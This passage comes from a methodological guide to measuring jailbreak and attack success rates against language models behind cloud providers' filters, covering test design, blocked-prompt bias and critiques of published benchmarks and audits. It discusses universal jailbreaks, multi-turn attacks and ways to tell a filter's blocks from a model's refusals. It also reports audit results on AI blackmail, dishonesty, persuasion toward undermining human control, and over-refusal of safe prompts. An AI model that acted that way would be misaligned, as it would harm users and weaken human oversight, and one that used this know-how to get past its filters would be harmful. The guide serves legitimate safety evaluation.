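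A filter is harder to notice when it returns a stock apology that looks like the model's own refusal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) describes blocking the harmful request and returning a fixed refusal as the most common way to use a filter.

An output filter can also cut an answer short. Many services stream answers, sending each piece of text as the model generates it. *AI GCP Model Armor*, documentation from the gateway software company Kong, warns that unsafe text may appear briefly before the stream ends with the stop reason "blocked by content safety". Without the stop reason, a field that records why the answer ended, the tester can't distinguish a blocked answer from one that reached its length limit. The judge also has to decide whether the partial answer already contains the forbidden content, since the user may have seen it.

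Testers can also record a block where none occurred, because filters can often flag content without blocking it. An unofficial guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, shows an Azure result in which the filter detected low-severity sexual content but let it through. A script that counts every detection as a block would misclassify this result.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by saving the complete response, including its error code, stop reason and filter fields. They can then decide later how to count blocks. The next section covers methods for handling fixed refusals that arrive without any of these fields.

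### Missed content and over-blocking

A filter can let harmful content through, which is a miss, or stop harmless content, which is over-blocking. Each error has its own rate:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful items let through}}{\text{all harmful items}} \qquad \text{over-blocking rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items stopped}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

A filter's false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Most filters give each item a score or grade and block everything at or above a threshold, so moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

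Suppose the museum's assistant receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. The filter grades 30 of the harmful prompts high, 40 medium, 20 low and 10 safe. It grades 3 of the 900 harmless prompts high, 15 medium, 54 low and 828 safe. The harmless prompts graded low might well include a question about a painting of a beheading.

- At a medium threshold, the filter blocks 70 harmful prompts and 18 harmless ones. The miss rate is 30 percent and the over-blocking rate is 2 percent.
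- If the museum raises the threshold to high, the filter blocks only 30 harmful prompts and 3 harmless ones. The miss rate rises to 70 percent, and over-blocking falls to 0.3 percent.
- If the museum lowers the threshold to low, the filter blocks 90 harmful prompts and 72 harmless ones. The miss rate falls to 10 percent, and over-blocking rises to 8 percent.

The effect on visitors also depends on how common harmful prompts are. At the low threshold, 90 of the 162 blocked prompts are harmful, or 56 percent. If the museum received 9,000 harmless prompts with the same 100 harmful ones, and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would block 720 harmless prompts, and only one in nine blocked prompts would be harmful.

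A test that sends only attacks can't measure over-blocking. A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score, so testers also need to send harmless prompts, preferably including some on sensitive subjects.

The names of the settings can also mislead. Google Cloud advises customers who want stricter enforcement to choose "Low and above", the setting that catches the most content. Microsoft defines its settings the same way, but its page reverses the descriptions, calling Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". A tester who follows those labels could choose the weakest filter when they want the strongest.

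### Tests of the filters alone

SEA-SafeguardBench tests filters separately from the models they protect. Tasawong and colleagues built it because most evaluations of filters use English or machine translations from English. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages.

- The general part takes 600 prompts with their answers from three existing English benchmarks. The researchers translated them by machine, and native speakers then edited every translation.
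- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts on 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, taboos and public figures.
- The content-generation part contains requests for articles or instructions about things people should not do in a particular country. Four annotators labelled each item as safe, sensitive or harmful.

The tested filters label items only as safe or harmful, so the researchers had to reassign the "sensitive" items. They counted sensitive answers as harmful but sensitive prompts as safe, reasoning that the model can still answer those prompts carefully.

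The commercial filters included Azure AI Content Safety, Google Model Armor, OpenAI's Moderation service and Lakera Guard. Each used a different scale, so Tasawong and colleagues converted the results to numbers between 0 and 1. They spaced Azure's whole-number scores from 0 to 7 evenly, so a 4 became 0.572. Model Armor's four levels became 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and Lakera's five verbal labels became 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. OpenAI's scores already ran from 0 to 1.

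The converted numbers share a scale but measure different things. Azure grades how severe the content is, whereas Model Armor's levels indicate confidence that the content belongs in a category. An obvious but mild insult could therefore score low on Azure and high on Model Armor.

The researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to avoid depending on one threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The curve shows how the two change as the threshold moves, and a perfect filter scores 100. The score depends only on the order in which a filter ranks the items, so the spacing of the converted numbers doesn't affect it.

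On the general prompts in English, Azure scored 80.0, Google's Model Armor 79.1, Lakera 82.4 and OpenAI 88.0. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta that anyone can download, scored 93.9. In the Southeast Asian languages, Azure averaged 74.5 and Model Armor 72.5. Google is one of the three institutions behind the paper, but favouritism is unlikely because Model Armor did about as badly as any filter service in the comparison.

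The AUPRC doesn't show how many harmful prompts got through, but the paper also reports false-positive rates and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the errors can be calculated from these. Of the 349 harmful English prompts in the general part, Azure missed about 201 (58 percent), Model Armor about 175 (50 percent) and Llama Guard 3 about 74 (21 percent). Azure wrongly flagged 18 of the 251 harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 30 and Model Armor 41.

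These counts don't show what a default installation on either platform would block. They probably rest on the usual cut-off of 0.5, which may differ from the platform's own threshold. Azure's scale from 0 to 7 also doesn't include its separate jailbreak detector. The benchmark covers more kinds of harm than Azure's four categories, including fraud, defamation and false information about elections, so some of Azure's misses are requests that its filter wasn't designed to catch.

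The choice of threshold can greatly affect a filter's measured performance. For Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, another downloadable filter, the F1 score peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, so a test at 0.5 would understate how well they can perform. When testers compare filters at one fixed threshold, the results partly reflect how the filters' makers scaled the scores.

Differences between languages are easier to interpret, because the general part uses the same prompts in every language. Azure's F1 score fell from 57.5 in English to 21.2 in Burmese. OpenAI's service caught none of the 349 harmful Burmese prompts. Its AUPRC in Burmese was 58.3, about what a filter that assigned scores at random would get, because 58 percent of the prompts are harmful.

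The same arithmetic affects the paper's most striking result. Azure's score fell to 37.6 on the English content-generation prompts and Model Armor's to 40.1, which Tasawong and colleagues attribute to the cultural knowledge those prompts require. But only about 22 percent of those prompts count as harmful, so random scoring would get about 22. The filters clearly did poorly, but part of the drop from their scores on the general part comes from the mix of prompts rather than worse performance.

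A further experiment put filters in front of two models. With Llama Guard 3 blocking harmful prompts, the share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.4 to 95.0 percent, while the share of prompts answered rather than refused fell from 81.5 to 61.6 percent. Much of that fall came from correctly blocking harmful prompts, although the paper treats it as a loss of usefulness. A hypothetical perfect filter, which blocked only the prompts labelled harmful, reduced the share to 54.3 percent. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 as the judge for most of the other safety tests on the general prompts. If they did the same here, Llama Guard 3 was partly judging the results of its own filtering.

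They also tried letting flagged prompts reach the model with a warning in the system prompt. With this approach, Llama 3.1 70B gave safe responses 91.4 percent of the time and answered 69.0 percent of prompts. A platform that worked this way would be hard to test from outside, because every refusal would come from the model but some would happen only because of the filter's warning.

### Permission to test, and samples cut short

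Microsoft permits any use of models sold by Azure that complies with its product terms and code of conduct, and most customers don't have to register. Its page on access lists no exception for security research. Some models come with further conditions. Grok models, for example, are subject to the acceptable use policy of their developer, xAI, which has the right to enforce it under Microsoft's terms. AWS looks for activity that violates its own terms or those of the model's developer, and its abuse-detection page lists no exemption for testers.

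A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests can't rely on good intentions. The safest course is to get the host's written permission beforehand, covering the account, the dates and the categories of attack. This permission does not by itself turn off the filters or monitoring. On Azure, the customer must apply separately for those changes. Such a test should never include child sexual abuse material, which AWS may report to the authorities.

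If monitoring flags an account, AWS may send questions to the account's e-mail address and can suspend access if the customer doesn't reply. Microsoft also notifies customers of suspected abuse and advises them to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption. It may slow down an account's requests or suspend the account. A testing firm should have someone reading the account's e-mail throughout the test.

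An interruption distorts the results most when the script sends its attacks in a fixed order. Suppose a tester plans 1,000 attacks, grouped by category, and the host suspends the account after 600. The last categories then have no results, and if they contain the most effective attacks, the measured success rate will be too low. If the tester had shuffled the attacks first, the 600 would still be a representative sample, provided the timing of the suspension had little to do with which attacks succeeded. With a success rate of 12 percent, the margin of error would grow only from about 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

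Rate limits can distort a sample less visibly. Where a host limits the number of tokens per minute, long prompts are more likely to exceed the limit, and a script that gives up after a few attempts will lose more of them. Some attacks rely on long conversations, so the missing items won't be typical. The script should log a rate-limit error separately from a block, wait, and send the same attack again. A blocked attack needs a retry only to check that the block is consistent. On Azure that retry costs money, because Microsoft charges for the filtering and the model call even when the filter blocks the content.

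## Separating the model's refusals from the platform's blocks

A tester who sees only a filtered endpoint can rarely say how much of the model's protection would remain on another host. The tester can judge this much better by running the same model in several arrangements and sending the same fixed set of attacks through each. Apart from chance, any difference in the results must come from whatever changed between the arrangements. Medical researchers call the groups in such a comparison arms, and the full design for an open-weight model on a cloud platform has four.

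| Arm | What the tester runs | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | The published weights on the tester's own machines, with no platform filter | The weights-only rate |
| Filters off | The platform's endpoint with its filters disabled | The attack success rate of the model as the platform serves it |
| Filters on | The same endpoint with its filters enabled | The end-to-end rate |
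| Filter alone | The platform's filter on stored prompts and answers, without the model | Which items the filter flags, whatever the model would have done |

Two subtractions then divide the platform's influence into parts:

$$\text{serving effect} = r_{\text{off}} - r_{\text{self}} \qquad\qquad \text{filter effect} = r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}$$

Here *r* is the attack success rate in each arm. The serving effect covers everything the host changes apart from the filter, such as rounded weights, a different chat template or an added system prompt.

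Suppose attacks succeed 30 percent of the time when the model is self-hosted, 33 percent on the platform with filters off and 10 percent with filters on. The platform's way of serving the model lets through an extra 3 percent of attacks, and the filter then stops 23 percent. A tester who skipped the filters-off test would see only a 20-point drop, so they would underestimate the filter's effect and miss the fault in the serving.

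The subtractions work only if nothing else changes. Each arm needs the same sampling settings, reasoning mode, limit on answer length and system prompt from the tester. The same judge should mark all the answers without knowing which arm they came from.

Sending each attack to every arm at about the same time also helps, because if a host suspends the account, all the arms lose the same attacks. The judge can also cause an interruption, because it has to read the forbidden text. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that OpenAI revoked the key used for both a comparison model and the judge, citing prohibited biological use. Agarwal searched the logs and found no answers that the flag had cut short or turned into refusals, so in this case the loss of access came after the runs it could have affected.

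Testers should also run harmless prompts through the same arms. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each one with a harmless counterpart. If the self-hosted model refuses the harmless version, its training has made it too cautious. If the model answers but the platform blocks the prompt, the platform's filter is too strict.

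If the platform sells its filter as a separate service, the tester can run the filter-alone arm by submitting the prompts and answers saved from the self-hosted arm. The tester can try other thresholds by resubmitting the same text, without generating new answers. The separate service may have different settings from the filter attached to the endpoint, so the tester should check that both flag the same prompts.

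### One thousand attacks

Suppose a tester runs an open-weight model without a platform's input filter and sends it 1,000 attacks, of which 300 succeed. The platform's filter blocks 600 of the same 1,000 attacks, including 210 of the 300 that succeeded. For simplicity, assume also that, apart from the filter, the platform runs the model exactly as the tester does, and that each attack gives the same result every time.

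| | Succeeds on the weights | Fails on the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | 210 | 390 | 600 |
| Filter lets the prompt through | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The same experiment yields three different rates:

- The end-to-end rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9 percent. A buyer who will stay on this platform with this filter needs this figure.
- The rate among unblocked prompts is 90 out of 400, or 22.5 percent. It describes the attacks that get past the filter.
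- The weights-only rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent. A buyer who will download the model or move to an unfiltered host needs this one.

Testers sometimes drop blocked prompts from the calculation because they never reached the model. Here, that would give 22.5 percent as the model's rate when the true figure is 30 percent. The 400 remaining prompts aren't a representative sample, because the filter removed a disproportionate number of prompts that would have worked against the model.

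The weights-only rate is an average over the blocked and unblocked prompts:

$$w = (1-b)\,u + b\,v$$

In this formula, *w* is the weights-only rate, *b* is the share of prompts the filter blocks, *u* is the success rate among unblocked prompts, and *v* is the success rate the blocked prompts would have had if run directly on the weights. In the example, *v* is 210 out of 600, or 35 percent, so *w* = 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.30. Dropping the blocked prompts means reporting *u* as *w*, which is correct only when *u* and *v* are equal.

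They would be equal if the filter were equally likely to block attacks that would work and attacks that would fail. It would then block 180 of the 300 attacks that would work, the same 60 percent it blocks overall. Of the 400 prompts left, 120 would succeed, which gives the correct 30 percent.

The error can also go the other way. A filter easily catches bluntly worded requests, which the model would probably have refused anyway, but a well-disguised request may get past both. Suppose the filter still blocks 600 prompts, but only 90 of them are among the 300 that would have succeeded without it. The other 210 get through, so the success rate among the 400 unblocked prompts is 52.5 percent, far above the weights-only rate. A tester can't tell from the filtered results alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

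Without the self-hosted arm, the tester knows that 90 attacks succeeded and 310 failed, but has no idea what the model would have done with the other 600. If it would have resisted them all, the weights-only rate is 9 percent. If all 600 would have succeeded, it is 690 out of 1,000, or 69 percent. In general, with *s* successes and *B* blocks among *n* attacks, the limits are:

$$\frac{s}{n} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{s+B}{n}$$

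Unlike a margin of error, these limits don't narrow when more attacks are sent. A test with 10,000 attacks and the same proportions would again give 9 to 69 percent. The limits apply to the model as this platform serves it, and to the published weights only if the serving effect is small.

A small amount of self-hosted testing can make the estimated success rate much more precise. If the tester picks 100 of the 600 blocked prompts at random, runs them on the weights, and 35 succeed, the estimate is 9 + 0.6 × 35 = 30 percent. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, whereas without this testing the possible rates spanned 60 points. The sample has to be random because the prompts that look most interesting may also be the most likely to work.

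### Blocked prompts in published tests

In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the security firm Superagent compares one closed and three open-weight models. It excludes blocked prompts so that the model gets no credit for a provider's filter. This affected only three prompts, all for Kimi K2.6, which the study reports separately. In a test of 300 prompts, three blocks could change the result by at most one percentage point, so the rule probably did no harm here. It would be a poor rule for an endpoint with an active filter, and it depends on recognising every block.

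In Agarwal's audit, one model's score depends greatly on whether blocked questions are counted. The WMDP-bio test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone cause harm. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a comparison model, took the test, a filter blocked 757 of them. Sonnet answered 26.4 percent of all the questions correctly, or 65.1 percent of those that weren't blocked.

These scores measure knowledge rather than attack success, but the same limits apply. About 336 answers were correct, so without the filter the score could have been anywhere from 26.4 to 85.9 percent. The three other models in the comparison scored between 85.0 and 88.9 percent, so Sonnet may know about as much biology as they do, or much less.

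Agarwal rightly labels the 26.4 percent a filter artifact and reports both figures. But the audit also fits a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. In that analysis, Sonnet has the lowest estimated ability of the three models. For the biology questions, the most likely explanation is that the fit counted blocked questions as wrong answers. If so, the ranking partly measures Anthropic's filter.

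The safest practice is to report the number of attacks sent, blocked by the platform, refused by the model, and successful. Readers can then calculate the end-to-end success rate, the success rate among unblocked prompts, and bounds on the weights-only rate.

### Pairs and repeats

Each attack goes through every arm, so the tester can compare results attack by attack. This paired analysis can reveal differences that don't show up in two overall percentages.

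Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed on the self-hosted weights and 320 succeed on the platform with filters off. If the tester had used a different random set of attacks for each setup, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily be chance. With the same attacks on both, the tester can see that 280 succeeded on both, 660 on neither, 20 only on the self-hosted weights, and 40 only on the platform.

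Only the 60 attacks with different results say anything about a difference between the arms. If the platform had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives a split as uneven as 40 to 20 less than 2 percent of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. The standard error of the difference also depends only on the attacks whose results changed:

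$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{x + y - \frac{(x-y)^2}{n}}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the numbers of attacks that succeeded in only one arm. With 20 and 40, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the margin of error about 1.5 points, so the 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pairing also helps check the filter comparison. Filters can stop an attack but shouldn't make one succeed. A few attacks may succeed only with the filters on because the model's answers vary, but if many do, something besides the filters changed between the arms, such as the model version.

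To pair results, an analyst needs the outcome of every prompt, which many published tests omit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* includes these outcomes for 81 models on the same 400 harmful requests, so anyone can compare two models prompt by prompt. The models received the requests without the 16 attack methods that the original HarmBench evaluation applies, so the data measure ordinary refusals more than resistance to jailbreaks. For a filtered service, a table like this would also need to distinguish blocks from refusals.

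One attempt per attack is often too few. If an attack works half the time and the tester sends it once to each of two identical arms, the results will differ half the time. *The Instability of Safety* suggests that attacks with inconsistent results are common enough to matter.

A tester can send each attack ten times to every arm and record the share of attempts that succeed. An attack that works in 6 of 10 attempts self-hosted and 8 of 10 on the platform has a difference of 0.2. The serving effect is the average of these differences over all the attacks, and its standard error is

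$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of attacks, not the number of attempts. Ten attempts at one attack resemble each other, so 1,000 attacks repeated ten times don't provide the evidence of 10,000 separate attacks.

Repeating attacks reduces only the uncertainty caused by varying responses to the same prompt. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the page for the industry consortium's AILuminate safety benchmark, also lists the choice of prompts and mistakes by the model that evaluates the answers as sources of uncertainty. More repeats don't make the prompts more representative or correct an evaluator model that keeps making the same mistake.

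Testing an input filter usually takes fewer repeats than testing the model, since a fixed classifier should give the same result for the same prompt. An output filter's result can change between attempts even if the filter is consistent, because the model may give a different answer each time.

### When the host won't turn its filters off

An independent tester usually can't switch off the filters on models that Microsoft sells. Without a filters-off arm, the tester can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of serving when comparing the self-hosted and filters-on arms.

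The filter-alone arm can help separate the model's refusals from the platform's blocks. The tester runs the stored prompts and answers from the self-hosted arm through the filter and counts the successful attacks that the filter doesn't block. In the example of 1,000 attacks, this predicts an end-to-end success rate of 9 percent. If 13 percent succeed at the endpoint, the tester has to explain a gap of 4 percentage points. If the endpoint blocks the same 600 prompts as the separate filter, the gap probably comes from how the host serves the model. If it blocks different prompts, the two filters probably have different settings.

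Predicting the end-to-end rate requires matching the weights-only results with the filter results prompt by prompt. In the example, the end-to-end rate is 9 percent because the filter blocks a larger share of the attacks that work than of those that fail. Multiplying the weights-only rate of 30 percent by the 40 percent of attacks that the filter lets through would wrongly give 12 percent. With the other filter, which blocks 600 prompts but only 90 of the successful ones, the end-to-end rate is 21 percent.

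For the same reason, a filter's own score can't show how well it will protect a particular model. HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard that scores filters by combining the share of harmful items each one catches with the share of harmless items it lets through. The two filters in the example catch the same number of attacks, so they would get the same score on these prompts if they also let through the same number of harmless items. Yet more than twice as many attacks succeed with one filter as with the other.

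Testers can also replace the filters-off arm with a different host that has no filter. This is much cheaper than self-hosting a very large model, but it changes both the host and the filter. The tester should first compare the two hosts on harmless prompts, using the checks for altered or substituted models. If their answers are similar, the unfiltered host is a reasonable stand-in, though it may still differ in ways that affect only harmful requests.

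A tester can also ask for special access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Z.ai reported giving outside evaluators access to a "helpful-only" or base model. It said the access had no filters or limits on the number of requests, and that it didn't log the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs. Such a model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its attack success rate would be far higher than the released model's, and it can't replace the filters-off arm. It could still be useful for the filter-alone arm, since it would produce plenty of forbidden answers for testing an output filter.

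Some filters return a fixed apology with no error code or stop reason. A model at an ordinary temperature tends to vary its refusals, so an identical sentence in reply to dozens of unrelated prompts suggests a filter, especially if the self-hosted copy never writes that sentence. An unusually fast response, or one with no output tokens reported, also suggests that the model never ran. A block is also more likely if the separate filter flags the same prompts.

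None of these signs is conclusive, because a model can learn a stock refusal in training, and an output filter acts only after the model has generated its response. Outside testers should therefore allow for a third label, "unclear".

Unclear cases don't affect the end-to-end rate, since the attack failed either way. It is safer to count them as blocks when calculating the limits on the weights-only rate. If 500 of the 600 stopped attacks in the example were definite blocks and 100 were unclear, counting all 600 as blocks would keep the limits at 9 and 69 percent. Counting the unclear cases as refusals would lower the upper limit to 59 percent, which might be too low.

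### Kimi K3 in two configurations

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, published in August 2026, shows how hard it is to explain a difference in results when several things change together. Agarwal tested the model in two configurations. In one, requests went through OpenRouter to Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a provider filter active. In the other, Together AI hosted the official weights in a 4-bit format, with reasoning off and no provider filter.

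| Test | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter on | Together AI, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour in a blackmail scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the method of judging |
| Honesty under pressure (higher is more honest) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade users towards undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade users towards plainly harmful aims | 0% | 58% |
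| Refusal of safe prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

The differences are large enough to support Agarwal's main conclusion that a single score for Kimi K3 would be misleading. The results from Moonshot's service alone would give a buyer a poor idea of how the model behaves on Together AI.

The causes are much less certain. Two hosts, two reasoning modes and a filter that is on or off make eight combinations. Agarwal tested two, which differed in host, reasoning mode and filter setting. In the audit's discussion, Agarwal attributes the change in refusals to the filter and the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning, but elsewhere says that reasoning and the filter both suppress bad behaviour. The data can't show how much each contributed, or whether a system prompt or another difference between the hosts was partly responsible.

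The evidence for the filter is strongest in the refusals of safe prompts. These were measured with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of them. A filter could easily cause that. A reasoning model can also return an empty reply if it reaches its output limit before starting the answer, although that seems less likely with short questions. The stop reasons would help to identify the cause.

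No comparable evidence supports the explanation for the honesty result. A filter might have blocked some of the conversations, or reasoning might have made the model more truthful. Comparing a run of the weights on Together AI with reasoning on to the existing Together AI result would have isolated the effect of reasoning, and comparing it to Moonshot's result would have shown the combined effect of the host and the filter.

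Agarwal calls the Moonshot result a lower bound on misbehaviour. This is true of the filter's effect, since the filter can only hide bad answers. But reasoning might make a model behave better on one test and worse on another, so the result isn't a reliable lower bound for the model in other reasoning modes.

Results are easier to compare when they come from one configuration. On Together AI, Kimi K3 behaved harmfully in 22 or 26 of 100 runs of the blackmail scenario but in none of the runs of the information-leaking or murder scenarios. The host, reasoning mode and filter were the same throughout, so the difference probably came from the scenario.

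The result most relevant to security is Kimi K3's score of 0.048 on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance where lower is better, but the audit's text doesn't state which configuration produced it. If Moonshot's filter was active, some of the apparent resistance may have come from the filter's blocks rather than the model's refusals.

The audit is self-published and has one named author. Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond four days before publication but hadn't yet received an answer. The audit describes all its logs as public, which would let others check the work, but it also says the public collection is missing Kimi K3's answers to the individual knowledge questions. Its figures for the blackmail scenario are inconsistent. The appendix gives 22 to 26 percent as the range between the two configurations, but the main text gives 4 percent for Moonshot and both 22 and 26 percent for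 Together AI. The results are good evidence that the two services behaved differently in August 2026, but they shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of Moonshot's filter.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a different comparison in its Safety Index, launched in December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), it runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints. Of the four arms, this corresponds to the self-hosted arm for open models and the filters-on arm for closed models.

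The index combines adapted versions of four public evaluations, including Fortress, with a new test of common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive cyberattacks and material that endangers children. Tests for malicious tool calls and extraction of a model's safety policy are planned for later versions, so a good score provides little evidence that a model resists prompt injection or data extraction.

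Each model's score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones. If the mean is an ordinary arithmetic one, the formula has this form:

$$S = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,C, \qquad \lambda > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*R* is the refusal rate, *C* is the compliance rate, and *λ* is the weight given to refusals. A model that refused everything would have a perfect *R* but a *C* of zero, so it couldn't get the maximum score.

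The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a filter could change a model's score. In the example of 1,000 attacks, the model resists 70 percent alone and 91 percent behind the platform's filter. Suppose it answers 98 percent of harmless requests alone and 90 percent with the filter. If refusals count for an illustrative two thirds of the score and harmless requests for the rest, the model would score about 79.3 alone and 90.7 behind the filter. The model itself would be unchanged, and the gain of about 11 points would come from someone else's product.

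Artificial Analysis justifies the different treatment by saying that the evaluation simulates how "a motivated actor" could engage with each model. This is a sensible way to measure what the public can get from a model. Anyone with the hardware can run an open model without a filter, whereas people who use a closed model through its developer's endpoint have to get past any safeguards the developer has added. If the open model were tested with a filter, the result would reflect a barrier that an attacker can leave out. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* makes the related point that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. The easiest available route therefore matters more to public safety than the average one.

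The same reasoning could justify an even harsher test of open models, because a motivated attacker can use a copy modified to remove refusals, like the two in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. The index's figure for the original weights may therefore overstate how safe an open model is when such an attacker uses it.

The index has a different weakness when used to choose between models. A closed model may score higher than an open one because of better training, its developer's filter, or both. Superagent's study has the same problem. It suggests that Claude resisted adaptive attacks better mainly because Anthropic's endpoint adds safeguards around the weights, but Ubicloud presents this as an interpretation, not a finding. Outsiders can't check it because they can't run Claude's weights without those safeguards.

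The index also doesn't measure how an open model performs behind a cloud platform's filter. The museum's assistant might run on a model with a mediocre score and still be protected from most attacks because the platform's filter stops them. The index would be more useful if the museum moved the assistant to its own machines.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which partly makes up for the unequal treatment. Suppose a closed model's endpoint stops 95 percent of harmful requests, with the API responsible for 60 points and the model for 35. Without the API's filter, the model might refuse anywhere from 35 to 95 percent of the requests. If an open model refuses 80 percent on its own, the data don't show which of the two has better training. If the API had stopped only 5 of the 95 points, the closed model would refuse at least 90 percent without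 the filter, more than the open model.

*NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the two companies developed the list of risks built into the index. Nvidia makes open-weight models and Microsoft hosts them, so both have an interest in which risks count, which raises a question about the index's independence. But testing open models without filters doesn't obviously help either company, because it leaves out the protection Microsoft sells with its hosting and compares Nvidia's unfiltered models with closed models at their most protected.

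Artificial Analysis could help cloud customers more by also publishing a result for each open model behind a named filter with stated settings. Readers could then see how much the filter contributes and whether the open model still does worse than closed models when both have filters.

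## Attack success rate: attempts, attackers and judges

An attack success rate is a fraction, and the tester decides what to count in the numerator and denominator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats each published rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that the tester should define precisely. The definition has to cover the unit counted, the number of tries, the attacker and the judge. Changing any of these can double or halve a model's rate.

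### What the tester counts

Suppose a tester sets 20 forbidden goals for the museum's assistant and holds five conversations about each, with eight messages per conversation. The assistant gives one forbidden answer in each of 12 conversations, and those conversations cover 6 of the goals. The tester can truthfully report a success rate of 1.5 percent (12 of 800 messages), 12 percent (12 of 100 conversations) or 30 percent (6 of 20 goals). The rate per goal is the most useful if the museum expects persistent attackers, because they need only one success.

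A conversation can also contain several attacks. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the networking and security company Cisco. In their multi-turn attacks, the attacker sends several messages and can react to the answers. They recorded 6,986 of these attacks but only 1,456 conversations. Their multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that worked, which could differ from the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked.

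FAR.AI's leaderboard counts attack methods instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a "universal jailbreak" as a method that succeeds on at least 75 percent of the 72 goals in one area, such as cyberattacks. Of 1,000 randomly assembled methods, 63 met that standard against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. This count suits a buyer worried about reusable attacks, but it leaves out methods that fall below the threshold. A model would have no universal jailbreaks if every method succeeded on 70 percent of the goals, just as it would if every method failed on all of them.

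### More tries and better attackers

If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success per try has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A model with a single-try attack success rate of 5 percent is therefore poorly protected against someone who can keep trying.

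Real tries often aren't independent. Suppose a model always answers 5 of 100 forbidden requests and never answers the other 95. The success rate is then 5 percent whether testers try each request once or fifty times. Most models probably fall between this case and full independence, with some requests that never work and others that work occasionally. For a given single-try average, such differences between requests can only lower the rate after many tries, so the formula gives an upper limit. Testers need to repeat the attacks to find the real rate.

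The attacker's skill can matter more than persistence. Timm and colleagues had an experienced red-teamer assemble 500 methods from the same set of techniques used for the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's methods were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent. Neither set contained any universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models ranked in the same order despite the large differences in percentages.

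FAR.AI fixed all those methods in advance. An adaptive attacker instead reads the model's answers and decides whether to retry, change direction or stop. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, warns that when one such attack outperforms another, the cause may be "simply a larger search budget". A fair comparison gives each attacker the same number of messages.

### Cisco's tests of open-weight models

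*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports Cisco's results for eight open-weight models. The testing was black-box, meaning that the testers sent prompts and read answers without being told how the system was built or whether it had guardrails (filters and other safeguards around the model).

The single-turn test used 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection, each sent once to every model. The multi-turn test combined 96 malicious intents with five conversational strategies, and conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the multi-turn attacks and also judged whether they succeeded.

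| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
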